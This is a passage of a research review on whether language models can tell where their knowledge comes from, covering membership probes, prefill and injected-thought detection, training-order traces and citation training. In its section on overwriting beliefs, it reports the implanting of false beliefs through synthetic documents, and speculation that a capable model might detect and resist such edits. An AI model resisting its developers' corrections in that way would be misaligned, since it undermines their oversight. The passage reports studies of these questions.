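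The paper reports that adding random noise to a block of early layers in one Qwen model cut CRM's AUROC from 0.948 to 0.540, and it calls this causal evidence. But the experiment measures the noise's effect on the detector and doesn't show that the model's answers depend on the signal. On present evidence, the model encodes the signal, but whether it uses the signal is unknown.

### Exposure or age?

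Even the claim about exposure is open to doubt, because the members and non-members differ in age. Yu's team used a collection called WikiMIA, and they report that its members come from Wikipedia before 20 March 2017 and its non-members from after 1 February 2018. A newer passage mentions newer people and events, which could produce different activations whether or not the model trained on that passage.

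Text from the two periods is easy to tell apart. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to identify members without using a language model. A classifier based only on word counts found 94.7% of WikiMIA's members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. At the same false-alarm rate, the best published method with access to a model had found 43.2%. Checking only whether the latest date in a passage fell before 2023 found 52.3%.

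*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reports a more direct test, which compared Wikipedia text that developers had held back from a model's training with Wikipedia text from after 2023. The model had trained on neither, but the standard membership tests still separated them because they were detecting the period the text came from. CRM was not among those tests, but it faces the same problem.

Das and colleagues date WikiMIA's non-members to after January 2023, about five years later than Yu's team does. If the 2018 date is right, the non-members may be mislabeled. The nine models came out in 2024, and their developers could easily have trained them on Wikipedia pages written in 2018 or soon after. The models would then have seen much of both sets, and age would be the main difference left to detect.

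In one check to try to rule out simpler explanations, Yu's team replaced the non-members with those closest in topic to the members, and the AUROC changed by no more than 0.06 in the three models they tested. But texts matched by topic can still differ in date. An article about a 2016 election and one about a 2023 election are close in topic but contain many different names.

They also repeated the experiment with excerpts from books, where CRM scored 0.84 to 0.97. This doesn't help much either, because, as Das's group point out, the non-members are books first published in 2023 or later, and counting words separates the two sets with an AUROC of 0.914. When no author appeared in both the training and the test data, the AUROC was still 0.803.

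The most informative result is CRM's failure on a third collection, MIMIR, where its AUROC fell to between 0.485 and 0.552, no better than guessing. Yu's team attribute this to a flaw in the collection. They describe its members as documents from the Pile and its non-members as Wikipedia and patent documents, so membership is confounded with the type of text.

That explanation is hard to accept. Duan, Suri and colleagues built MIMIR for *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) by drawing members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set, matched by source. *PDR* (2026), a later paper on detecting training data, says that this shared origin removes most of the difference in age between the two sets. If the sets had contained different types of text, a classifier should have separated them more easily, because it could have used the type as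 a clue. The scores fit the age explanation better, because the signal disappeared without a difference in age.

They don't prove it, though. MIMIR's labels are correct for models trained on the Pile, such as Pythia, but Yu's team tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Those models may well have trained on the Wikipedia articles in both sets, in which case the sets wouldn't differ in exposure. Exposure may also have little detectable effect. Duan and colleagues tried five standard membership tests on Pythia models and found that none exceeded an AUROC of 0.58 on Wikipedia text. Models usually train on each text only about once, and on average 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in an unseen Wikipedia passage occurred in the training data.

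Running CRM on Pythia with MIMIR would be a much better test, since the labels would be correct and the texts similar in age. A score clearly above 0.5 would be evidence that CRM detects exposure. CRM's current results show that a model's activations differ between older and newer passages, and exposure is only one possible reason.

### Do these signals affect the answer?

None of the probes above shows that a model uses the information they detect. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for something in the network that controls whether the model follows the prompt or what it learned in training.

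Researchers gave models a false statement and a question, such as "Paris is in England" and "Where is Paris?", and told them either to use the statement or to ignore it. A model passed only if it answered correctly under both instructions, with "England" when told to use the statement and "France" when told to ignore it. After extra training on the task, Llama-3.1-8B passed on about 90% or more of the statement-question pairs.

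Because the two prompts in each pair differ only in the instruction, the team could copy activations from one run into the other and see which ones changed the answer. The network's attention components bring in information from earlier tokens, and copying their outputs in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the model from one source to the other. The team then searched layer 16 for a single direction, u, that had the same effect. They copied only the part of the hidden state that lay along u, and adjusted u until this reversed the model's choice.

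With this direction, they could set the choice by hand:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + c·u

The formula replaces the component of the hidden state h along u with a chosen value c and leaves the rest unchanged. The experiment used c = 6 for the prompt and c = −6 for memory. With this edit and no written instruction, the trained model passed 83% of the pairs, compared with 95% when it had the instruction and no edit.

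The same direction also worked in the original chat model, even though that model had never trained on the task. It passed on 73% of the pairs, far more than with the written instruction alone. The base model passed on none without examples but did very well with ten in the prompt. The team found similar directions in a Gemma and a Mistral model. The better a model was at the task, the further apart the two instructions pushed its values along the direction (a correlation of 0.908).

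The choice between sources settles by about layer 16, while the answer itself seems to arrive around layer 24. This order suggests that the direction acts as a switch that influences which answer the model retrieves. The experiment didn't test whether the model also keeps a record of where an answer came from, which it could use afterwards.

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, raise another concern about steering experiments. Pushing a model's activations along a direction may change its answer even if the model doesn't use that direction on its own. To test whether it does, they varied how much authority a prompt gave to a false claim. One version said "The grass is definitely purple", and another described an unverified rumour that the grass was purple. The model then had to name the grass's colour. In one set of tests, Qwen2.5-7B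 followed the false claim 90% of the time with the more authoritative wording and 14% with the less authoritative wording.

The team estimated an authority direction from prompts in which the claim was true, so that the direction could not simply encode a conflict. For each pair of conflicting prompts, they then exchanged the activation values along that direction. The rumour prompt received the value from the "definitely" prompt, and the reverse. These were values that the model had produced by itself, so the exchange did not push it into an artificial state. They repeated it in eight layers and measured the result with a quantity they call gap closure:

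gap closure = [(p_L′ − p_L) + (p_H − p_H′)] / (p_H − p_L)

p_H and p_L are the rates at which the model follows the claim in the high- and low-authority versions, and the primes mark the same rates after the exchange. Gap closure was 68% in Qwen, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in an OLMo model. Exchanges along random directions had almost no effect.

These percentages make the effect look larger than it is, because the formula adds the changes in two rates. Suppose the model follows the claim 90% of the time in one version and 10% in the other, and the exchange changes these rates to 63% and 37%. Each rate has moved 27 points, about a third of the 80-point gap, but gap closure is 54/80, or 68%. A complete exchange of behaviour would score 200%. The authority direction therefore accounts for roughly a third of the effect of wording in Qwen and about a seventh in OLMo. The evidence is clearest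 for Qwen, because in Llama and OLMo the authority direction did only slightly better than the strictest control directions.

Still, this is better evidence of use than steering provides, at least for one kind of question. The direction estimated from the colour questions did not carry over well to others. When Shih and colleagues asked what objects are made of, it closed only 9% of the gap, while a direction estimated from materials questions closed 57%. But when the team inserted values from the colour questions along the materials direction, they closed 68%. So the model seems to keep similar information about authority in both tasks, but along different directions.

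The contrast between what a model encodes and what it uses was sharper for questions about US states and countries. A direction found on one topic separated high- from low-authority prompts in the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. Yet swapping values along that direction had almost no effect on which source the model followed, so the probe's accuracy was little guide to what drove the answers. The team edited only one layer at a time in this experiment, compared with eight for the colour results, and editing more layers at once might have had a larger effect.

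### Can a model say which source it used?

None of these experiments asked a model where its answer came from and then checked the reply. Tests of whether models cite documents correctly come closest, but Yu and colleagues note that a model can cite the right document while recalling the fact from training, or use a document without citing it.

The prompts that Brink's group built would allow a simple test, because each leaves only one possible source for the name. Researchers could ask the model whether it had found the name in the passage or already knew it. But the model could answer correctly just by checking whether the name appears in the passage. This would be a reasonable inference and useful to users, though it wouldn't show that the model had any access to how it produced the name.

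To tell the two apart, researchers would need to test the model on facts that it knows and that also appear in the prompt. The source can't be inferred from the text in these cases, so they would need another way to know the right answer. Minder's direction might provide one. They could use it to push the model towards the prompt or towards memory, ask which source it had used, and see whether its reply depended on which way they had pushed it.

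## Can a model tell its own words from someone else's?

The invented football coach came from the model's own earlier reply. A model that recognised the name as its own would at least have a reason to doubt it. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted the word-pair test of human reality monitoring for six open models: two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, each in two variants, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

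### Testing models with word pairs

Each trial presented a first word and either a second word or a blank. The model had to copy the second word if there was one and otherwise think of its own. It also rated how closely the two words were related, judged whether the second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own), and gave its confidence from 1 to 6.

In the first experiment, the models judged each word right away, either in the same reply or two turns later. All six identified every self-generated word correctly, but the prompt still showed a blank where the word had gone, so a model could identify these words just by checking for the blank. Accuracy on supplied words varied widely. In the version with separate turns, Llama 3.3 got 100% of them right and the smaller standard Gemma got 47.9%.

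Many of these errors began when the model miscopied a supplied word. Given "bread" and "butter", a model might write "toast" as the second word, which Ranjan and colleagues call a reading hallucination. If the model then answers "internal", that is scored as an error, even though "toast" was its own word. Reading hallucinations were the strongest predictor of wrong answers about supplied words. For correctly copied words, predicted accuracy was above 95% in four of the six models.

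The smaller standard Gemma, by contrast, misread 63.2% of supplied words when it did everything in one reply and only 10.4% when it took the steps in separate turns. But its accuracy on the words it had copied correctly fell from 100% to 53.5%, so with separate turns it was mostly failing at the judgement itself.

### What happens after a delay

The second experiment was closer to a human memory test. A model worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Each question showed the first word of a pair and asked where the second had come from. Half of the conversations included feedback after every answer. The team ran 4,800 conversations, which produced 72,000 judgements.

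| | Supplied words | Self-generated words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| All conversations | 66.4% | 47.6% | 57.0% |

The advantage had moved from self-generated words to supplied ones. But a model can do well on supplied words just by answering "external" most of the time. To separate this kind of bias from a real ability to tell the sources apart, researchers use a measure called d′:

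d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of self-generated words that the model labels internal, and F is the share of supplied words that it labels internal. The function z converts each share to a position on a normal curve. Suppose a model labels 80% of words external, regardless of their source. It gets 80% of the supplied words right and 20% of its own, but H and F are both 0.2, so d′ is zero.

Without feedback, d′ was close to zero for most of the models, which mostly tended to answer "external". Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a d′ of 2.01 on the shorter lists (the highest possible value was about 2.8) and 1.62 on the longer ones. Ranjan and colleagues argue that the advantage for supplied words supports the theory that perceived items leave richer traces in memory. That is hard to reconcile with a d′ near zero, because a model with richer traces of the supplied words should be able to tell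 them from its own.

Reading hallucinations don't explain the result either. Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 79.1% of the supplied words they had copied correctly, only slightly above their overall score. They were wrong most often about the words they had filled into blanks themselves, where there was nothing to misread.

The wording of the question might have contributed. It showed the first word of the pair, which the user had always supplied, and asked about the second. A model that confused the two would always answer "external". The experiment doesn't test this, but showing the second word as well would be an easy check.

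People show the same bias, but they also have a real ability to tell the two sources apart. The models' bias also depended on when they were asked. In the immediate tests, they erred only by labeling supplied words as their own.

A more basic difference is that people in these experiments have to rely on memory, whereas the models still had the whole conversation in the context window. To answer correctly, a model only had to find the pair that contained the test word and see whether the second word was blank. Most of the models failed to do this. The conversation may have been incomplete, though, because the team left the context length at the default of the software that ran the models, and a conversation longer than that limit would lose its earliest turns. But Llama 3.3 did well on the same lists, so lost turns probably don't explain all the failures, provided that the other models had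 similar limits.

### Feedback and confidence

The feedback told a model whether its last answer was right and, during the test, which source was correct. As the table shows, feedback closed the accuracy gap between the two kinds of words because the models answered "external" less often, but it didn't raise average accuracy. It also made reading hallucinations more common, and on the shorter lists their odds were 3.7 times as high with feedback as without it.

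The shorter lists affected individual models very differently. Llama 3.3's d′ rose to 2.28, while the smaller standard Gemma's fell to −0.95, so it tended to give the wrong answer. A shortcut could explain part of that negative score. If a list has five words of each kind and a model repeats the correct answer to the previous question, it will be right only four times in nine. But this would produce a d′ of only about −0.3, so the shortcut can't fully explain the result.

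Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy after a delay. In conversations that contained both right and wrong answers, the models' average confidence in the two differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Confidence depended far more on which model was answering. Even in the immediate tests, the relation between confidence and accuracy was unstable. The gamma coefficient, which measures that relation, was 0.77 for the smaller standard Gemma when it did the whole task in one reply and −0.28 when it took separate turns.

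Llama 3.3 became more accurate with feedback on the shorter lists, but the AUROC for using its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones was 0.34, well below chance. That figure needs care because it combines two kinds of words, and the model was more confident about one kind than the other. Among supplied words alone, feedback improved the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

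Ranjan and colleagues tested no frontier models. Only one of the models they tested did well after a delay, but its result suggests that the failure isn't universal. Llama 4 has more weights in total than Llama 3.3 but uses only some of them for each token, and it did about as well as the smaller models. The team suggests that the number of weights in use matters more than the total, but they tested only one model of this type, so it's too early to say.

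### Words put in a model's mouth

Research on frontier models has mostly used another method. A developer writes the start of a model's reply, or a whole earlier reply, and has the model continue from there. This text, called a prefill, is in the model's own turn, so the turn labels don't show who wrote it.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of options, such as indie games and blockbuster games. They kept the questions on which a model made the same choice across seven wordings, then inserted text that argued for the other option. Afterwards they asked the model whether all its earlier text was its own. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. With the most favourable prompt, it noticed 95% of insertions into its reasoning.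 Warning models about possible insertions also raised detection but caused more false alarms.

Models often returned to their usual preference without reporting anything odd. Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of cases when the inserted text was a complete earlier reply. It might have recognised the text as foreign without reporting it, or it might just have stated its existing preference for indie games.

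Whether a model notices that words aren't its own seems to depend heavily on style and other surface features. When Wang and colleagues had a different model rephrase the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models became much more likely to flag it. On programming tasks, some models were more likely to claim they had written a solution if it had worked. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in another model's messages. This is in a sense ordinary source monitoring, but it is easily misled, and good scores can be deceptive. On the programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

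A more controlled test used the same conversations for every model and replaced individual replies. Opus 4.6 was the best of 14 models at telling replaced replies from original ones, with an AUROC of 0.80. When the researchers simply asked the models to continue such a conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement.

### Does a model check what it meant to say?

Anyone who knows a model's style well could make some of these judgements. A model might also have evidence that no outside reader has, namely the response it was about to generate before the prefill replaced it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models use this evidence.

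He gave a model an ordinary sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then filled in the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models typically said that it was an accident. Next, he repeated the test after altering the model's activations on the sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. This took three steps:

1. Record the activations at the end of the request "Tell me about bread", just before the model replies.
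2. Subtract the average activations for the same request about 100 other words. The result, v, is a concept vector, a pattern that stands for bread.
3. Add the vector to one layer's activations, h, on each token of the sentence:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength of the injection. With the bread vector injected, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for saying it.

Across 50 combinations of sentence and word, injecting the matching concept made Opus 4.1 disown the word less often. Injecting a random other concept did not have the same effect, so a disturbance alone wasn't enough. Injecting the matching concept after the prefill, when the model was asked whether it had meant the word, didn't work either. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and many of the other models showed a weaker one. The paper plots how often models disowned the word but gives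 no number for the drop.

The model's judgment therefore depends on its internal states from before the word appeared. Lindsey interprets these states as something like a prior intention, which is plausible because he recorded the vectors when the model was about to talk about the concept. But the injection might instead have made the sentence seem to be about bread. The model could then have judged "bread" a reasonable reply without using any record of what it had intended. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, which rules out the crudest version of this objection, but a model can copy a sentence correctly and still associate it with bread.

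G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for a stored intention in another way. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and describe it, then to say whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. When they began the answer with "Haggis is", the model usually identified the prefill. Haggis is a good answer to the request, so the model must have relied on something other than how well the answer fit the request.

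As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens. Once the answer was complete, the researchers replaced the stored results for the user's request with those from a different request, "Describe haggis". The text of the answer stayed the same, but the model no longer called it prefilled. In the five topics where detection was reliable, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. Afterward, it was below 0.01 in four of them and 0.16 in the fifth. A similar swap also led the model to disown answers it had freely written, at some point in the procedure, in all eight topics tested.

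G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. However, the stored results are also the model's only access to what the user asked. After the swap, it may have taken the request to be "Describe haggis", so an answer about haggis would look normal. Asking it to repeat the request after the swap would help separate these explanations, because if it repeated "Describe haggis", there would be no need to assume a stored intention.

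The same study found a quieter sign that models recognise their own text. It measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy was three to four times lower when models read their own output than when they read other text. For scale, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. In a comparison of five large chat models answering the same questions, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap was absent in models with about two billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion.

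Part of this effect comes from an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. The model apparently doesn't use that signal when asked about prefills. Swapping only its representations of surprise and entropy didn't change its verdict, while swapping the rest changed it as much as the full swap did. So the model's responses to its own text and its reports about that text rely at least partly on different signals.

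### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

Lindsey also used concept vectors to test more directly whether a model can notice a "thought" injected into it. He told the model that he might inject one, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. To pass, the model had to say that it noticed something before it mentioned the concept, so it couldn't rely on reading the word in its own reply.

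In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated this test with 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in up to 54% of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injected thought when there was none.

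Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple". The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its mistakes should have been related to it. The researchers argue that the model detects only that something is unusual, then either guesses or eventually says the right word because the injection makes the concept more likely to come up in its reply.

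Other experiments support a distinction between noticing an injection and naming the injected concept. When injection stopped before the model began its reply, the model noticed it about as often but mentioned the concept much less, especially when the injection was in later layers. Correct guesses also tended to come later in a reply than wrong ones. In a third experiment, the researchers replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the concept word, such as "Bread". This improved Qwen's naming of the concept (by up to 18 percentage points) more than its noticing of the injection (by up to 11). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) likewise found that separate circuits in different layers handle noticing and naming.

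It is uncertain whether models even notice the injection. At one setting where the injection test worked relatively well, Qwen also claimed in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either claim, which suggests some real sensitivity, but the injection clearly made it more willing to agree to strange claims. Lederman and Mahowald had earlier argued that models have direct access to the injection, because models reported it more often in themselves than in another model. The two researchers lost confidence in this argument when a longer prompt about the model itself also lowered the reporting rate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) also questions whether a model that notices an injection represents its own state or merely reacts to an irregularity.

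These objections apply less directly to the prefill experiment. The model didn't have to name a concept there, because the word was already in the text. Only the matching concept reliably changed its answer. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network, whereas models detected injected thoughts best about two-thirds of the way through. So a model may be able to check a word against its earlier states even if it can't say what those states contained. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that open models can detect an injection that was present only while they processed the first turn, so some trace of an altered state can affect a later report. Lederman and Mahowald point out that information about the concept can persist this way without the model recognising it.

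A check of this kind would do little about the invented coach. It can catch a word that the model wouldn't have chosen, but the model did choose the coach's name. The name would match whatever intention the model had stored, so the check would correctly identify it as the model's own. Flagging the name as doubtful would also require detecting that the model had no good basis for choosing it.

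## Do a model's weights record where and when a fact was learned?

If the coach's name did come from training, the user might want to know which document it came from and when the model learned it. Developers don't normally label training text with either, but training might leave a trace anyway. The clearest evidence of such a trace is about when a fact was learned, and it comes from the six-batch experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues.

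### Six batches in a known order

The team replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random strings such as "sjdhf" to be sure that the model hadn't seen them before. So that they would know the order of training, they then trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on questions and answers about six groups of these people, one group at a time, going through each group's material five times before moving on to the next.

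Afterwards they asked about each name in a wording the model had never seen in training, such as "What does sjdhf mean?" They recorded the activations at the end of the question and averaged them over all the names in a batch. Call these six averages c₁ to c₆. The team drew a direction from the first average to the last and measured how far along it each batch lay:

position of batch i = c_i · (c₆ − c₁)

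This method puts the first and last batches at opposite ends more or less automatically, so only the order of the middle four is informative. Those four could have fallen in any of 24 orders, and they fell in the order of training in each of four runs with different names. A direction drawn only from the fifth batch to the sixth also put the earlier batches in the right order. Directions based on two neighbouring early batches did slightly worse, misplacing a few batches.

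Averages over thousands of names can line up neatly even if the individual names overlap a great deal, as they did here. The team therefore trained probes on 80% of the names from two batches and tested them on the rest. The best probes could tell the first batch from the last with more than 90% accuracy. Neighbouring batches were harder to separate, especially early ones.

A model could state a name's batch with roughly 80% accuracy in a simpler version of the experiment with only two batches, where guessing would give 50%. The team trained the model to answer A or B for some of the names and tested it on the others. The model could therefore report the information, but it needed training to do so. Nobody has shown that a model will report it unprompted.

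### What the direction measures

The direction appears to reflect both how recently and how much the model trained on a name. When the team retrained the model on an earlier batch after the sixth, that batch moved to the most recent end, so the direction doesn't record when the model first trained on a name. Training for 15 passes through a batch, instead of the usual five, moved it further towards the recent end. Names that the model had not yet trained on lay at the opposite end, and a direction drawn from unseen to seen names also sorted the batches by training order.

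A single quantity such as familiarity could produce all of these results if it grew with each exposure and faded while the model trained on other things. Familiarity might show up as confidence, so the team selected names from an early and a late batch such that seven statistics of the model's output, including its entropy, had the same joint distribution in both groups. At most positions in the question, probes trained on these names did about as well as probes trained on an equal number of random names. Measures based on sampled continuations of the text explained a few percentage points more. Confidence is at best a small part of the signal, though familiarity could take forms these statistics miss.

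Fading familiarity is a weaker explanation for the results of another test. The team shuffled all six batches together and trained the model on the mixture for 30 more passes. Every name now had the same recent history, but probes could still tell the first batch from the last with about 63% accuracy. With more natural names, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy fell from about 80% to about 60%.

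Perhaps the direction reflects the average time of all exposures. With five early exposures to each name and m later ones in the mixture, the difference in average time between two batches shrinks to 5/(5 + m) of its original size. It would halve after five mixed passes and fall to a seventh after thirty. Probe accuracy, however, dropped in the first few passes and then stayed mostly flat. This doesn't rule out averaging, because accuracy need not fall in proportion to the difference, and the team leaves the question open. They suggest that the trace may persist because the training objective doesn't reward removing it.

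The trace is also tied more to names than to individual facts. In another experiment, two batches covered the same people but contained different questions about them, such as date of birth in one and occupation in the other. Probes identified which batch had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training erased even that trace. A model might therefore carry a fair trace of when it last trained on text about a football club, but hardly any of when it learned the coach's name.

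The nearest equivalent in people is the sense of how long ago something happened, which is also graded and works best for the recent past. People can also work out a date from details, such as a heavy coat at a wedding, which suggests winter. The model had no such details to use because the batches differed only in their names.

### Does ordinary training leave the same trace?

These models were small, with at most eight billion weights, and the team trained them on the batches after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Pretraining is different because developers shuffle the text. Krasheninnikov's group suspect that the direction already exists in pretrained models, because it was nearly the same in all four runs, but they did not test this on pretraining data.

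Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, also found a trace of pretraining order while looking for a way for developers to prove that someone else's model derives from their own. Models tend to assign slightly higher probability to text from later in training, so the team correlated the probability of each training passage with its position in the training order. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose training order is public.

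The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. Chance variation in a correlation is about 1/√n for n passages, so a correlation of 0.01 is overwhelming evidence with a million passages, where it is ten times the chance variation, but can't be detected with 100, where it is a tenth of the chance variation. The trace is durable. In one OLMo model, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens.

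Pretraining order therefore leaves a detectable trace in the weights. But the test requires the developer's record of that order and a huge number of passages. It provides almost no information about any single document, and it gives no reason to think that a model can use the trace.

Even a perfect record of training order would not give the age of a fact, because developers shuffle training data and may also train on old documents late. The re-exposure result suggests that if a developer finished training with a newspaper archive from the 1990s, the club's coach from that decade would look like the model's newest knowledge. Training order would match the order of events more closely if the developer updated the model with each month's news, but still not perfectly, because news articles also mention former coaches.

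### Overwriting a belief

A trace of recent training could matter when developers try to change what a model believes. In synthetic document fine-tuning, for example, developers train a model on thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents, written by another model, that treat a claim as true. Krasheninnikov's group ask whether a capable model might recognise that it learned such a belief recently and resist it. A model that found one implanted belief might also identify others it learned at the same time.

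In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence against such a record, at least in the models they studied. They implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. If the model could tell which claims it had learned recently, it could have used that information to reject them. Its belief in the implanted claims weakened only slightly, although claims that contradicted basic science were more fragile in other tests.

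The activations revealed more. Slocum's team implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to separate false statements from true ones. The true implants served as a check, because a probe that only detected recent training would wrongly label them false. The probes caught most of the false claims, but missed every one about events after the model's training cutoff and three of five about recent events before it. When the team left out the true implants, probes caught the claims about events before the cutoff more easily. The recency of the training or the style of the synthetic documents may have helped them.

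Training can also stop a model from reporting where a belief came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to build a model that would believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim in the tag before each document. Before this training, when the model went along with a tagged claim, it almost always said the claim came from the prompt. On simple questions about claims the model hadn't trained on, the share of answers that relied on the claim without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%.

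Claims about events after the cutoff were an exception on the harder tests, where the model more often identified the prompt as their source. Sutradhar and Roger attribute this to the model having no prior knowledge of the events. That would be sensible source monitoring, since a model can't have learned in training about something that happened later. But the cause may have been simpler, such as unfamiliar names.

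### Putting dates on the training text

Developers don't have to rely on accidental traces, because they can supply labels during training. *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a formula that helps to explain what a label changes. If f is the source of a text, a model without labels predicts the next word x from the context c by averaging over possible sources:

p(x | c) = Σ p(x | c, f) · p(f | c)

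The same reasoning applies if f is a year. Suppose articles from 2016 give the old coach's name with probability 0.9 and articles from 2019 give it with probability 0.1. If the question fits both years equally well, the model gives the old name a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A "2019" label identifies the year, so the probability drops to 0.1.

Dhingra and colleagues used year prefixes to try to get this effect. They trained versions of Google's T5 model on news articles from 2010 to 2018 and asked about facts that change, scoring each answer by its overlap with the correct words. The prefix raised the score from 28.1 to 29.6 out of 100 for those years, and from 19.8 to 22.2 for 2019 and 2020. When asked who coached Real Madrid in 2015, the model without prefixes named Zinedine Zidane, while the one with prefixes named Carlo Ancelotti.

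No model correctly predicted a change that happened after its training period. The gain for 2019 and 2020 came from facts that had stayed the same. But as the year in the question moved into the future, the model with prefixes did lose confidence faster in facts that had changed before. When updated with 10,000 training steps on a mixture of old and new articles, it also matched a model retrained for 300,000 steps and kept its older knowledge.

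The prefix takes almost no extra compute per article, but it requires reliable dates. It dates each fact only approximately, because an article's publication date isn't the period for which its claims hold, and only about 4% of the sentences mentioned a year from 2010 to 2018. The smallest model the team tried got no better at facts that change over time. The prefix also doesn't teach the model to say when something was true, since during training the date is always given and the model predicts the text.

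Some later projects keep time periods apart by using separate sets of weights. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained "expert" models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. For a question with a date, the system ignores every expert whose training period ends after that date and combines the predictions of the others. This reduced by up to 15% the errors in which the system used knowledge from after that date. *DatedGPT* (2026) uses 12 complete models whose training data ends in successive years from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion weights and was trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens. Users of either system know how recent its knowledge can be only because the developers kept the data apart.

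Source labels can also speed up training, by up to 33% in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). That paper put web addresses in front of documents and dropped them near the end of training so that the model would also work without them. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments on artificial languages, that models trained with labels were worse at working out the hidden features of a text from a short prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer. Labels could therefore make a model worse at answering a short, undated question about a football coach.

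### Teaching a model to name its source

To cite a source, a model must recall the source's label from the fact. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried this with a model of 1.1 billion weights and 100,000 short documents of invented biographical facts. Each document had an identifier made from the surnames in it. They trained the model on all the documents, then trained it to answer questions with citations for half of them and tested it on the other half.

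Putting the identifier once at the start or end of a document worked poorly. The team suspect that the model linked it to the document as a whole instead of to individual facts. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. When the model answered correctly, its first choice of document was right 47.3% of the time. The surnames in the identifiers could have given it a hint, but with random numbers instead, its first choice was still right 39.8% of the time. The repetition made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Citation also improved only when the model saw each document several times with its sentences in different orders.

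Citing real documents proved much harder. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents written after the models' training cutoff, and identified each document by its title. When titles were only added to the text, a model with seven billion weights got 2.4% of its citations right for the scientific papers and 2.4% for the invented documents. Repeating the title after every fact barely helped.

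So the team also trained the model on generated questions and answers that linked facts to titles in both directions. Citation precision rose to 32.6% for the papers and 24.4% for the invented documents. The additional text was about seven times the size of the original collection.

Their results also show that memorising a label does little by itself to help a model name the source of its answers. Showing the model the same labelled documents more often raised its accuracy at naming a document, given its full text, from 27.0% to 74.6%, but its accuracy at naming the document behind one of its own answers fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With the generated questions, accuracy on this second task was 54.2%.

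Guessing from the topic doesn't fully explain this success. In a version with only the invented documents, about 40% of citations were correct even where many other titles resembled the answer more closely than the correct title did. But guessing helps a lot with Wikipedia, because a page's title usually names its subject. Even a model that had not trained on the labelled documents got 20% of its Wikipedia citations right.

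A correct citation may not identify where the model learned the fact. Khalifa's team put each fact in a single document, and Huang's model could have learned the contents of the invented documents only from those documents, so in both cases the document that supports an answer is also its origin. With an ordinary fact, such as a coach's name, a model might learn it from hundreds of match reports but cite the club's Wikipedia page, which supports the answer but may have contributed little to it.

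## What year does a model take it to be?

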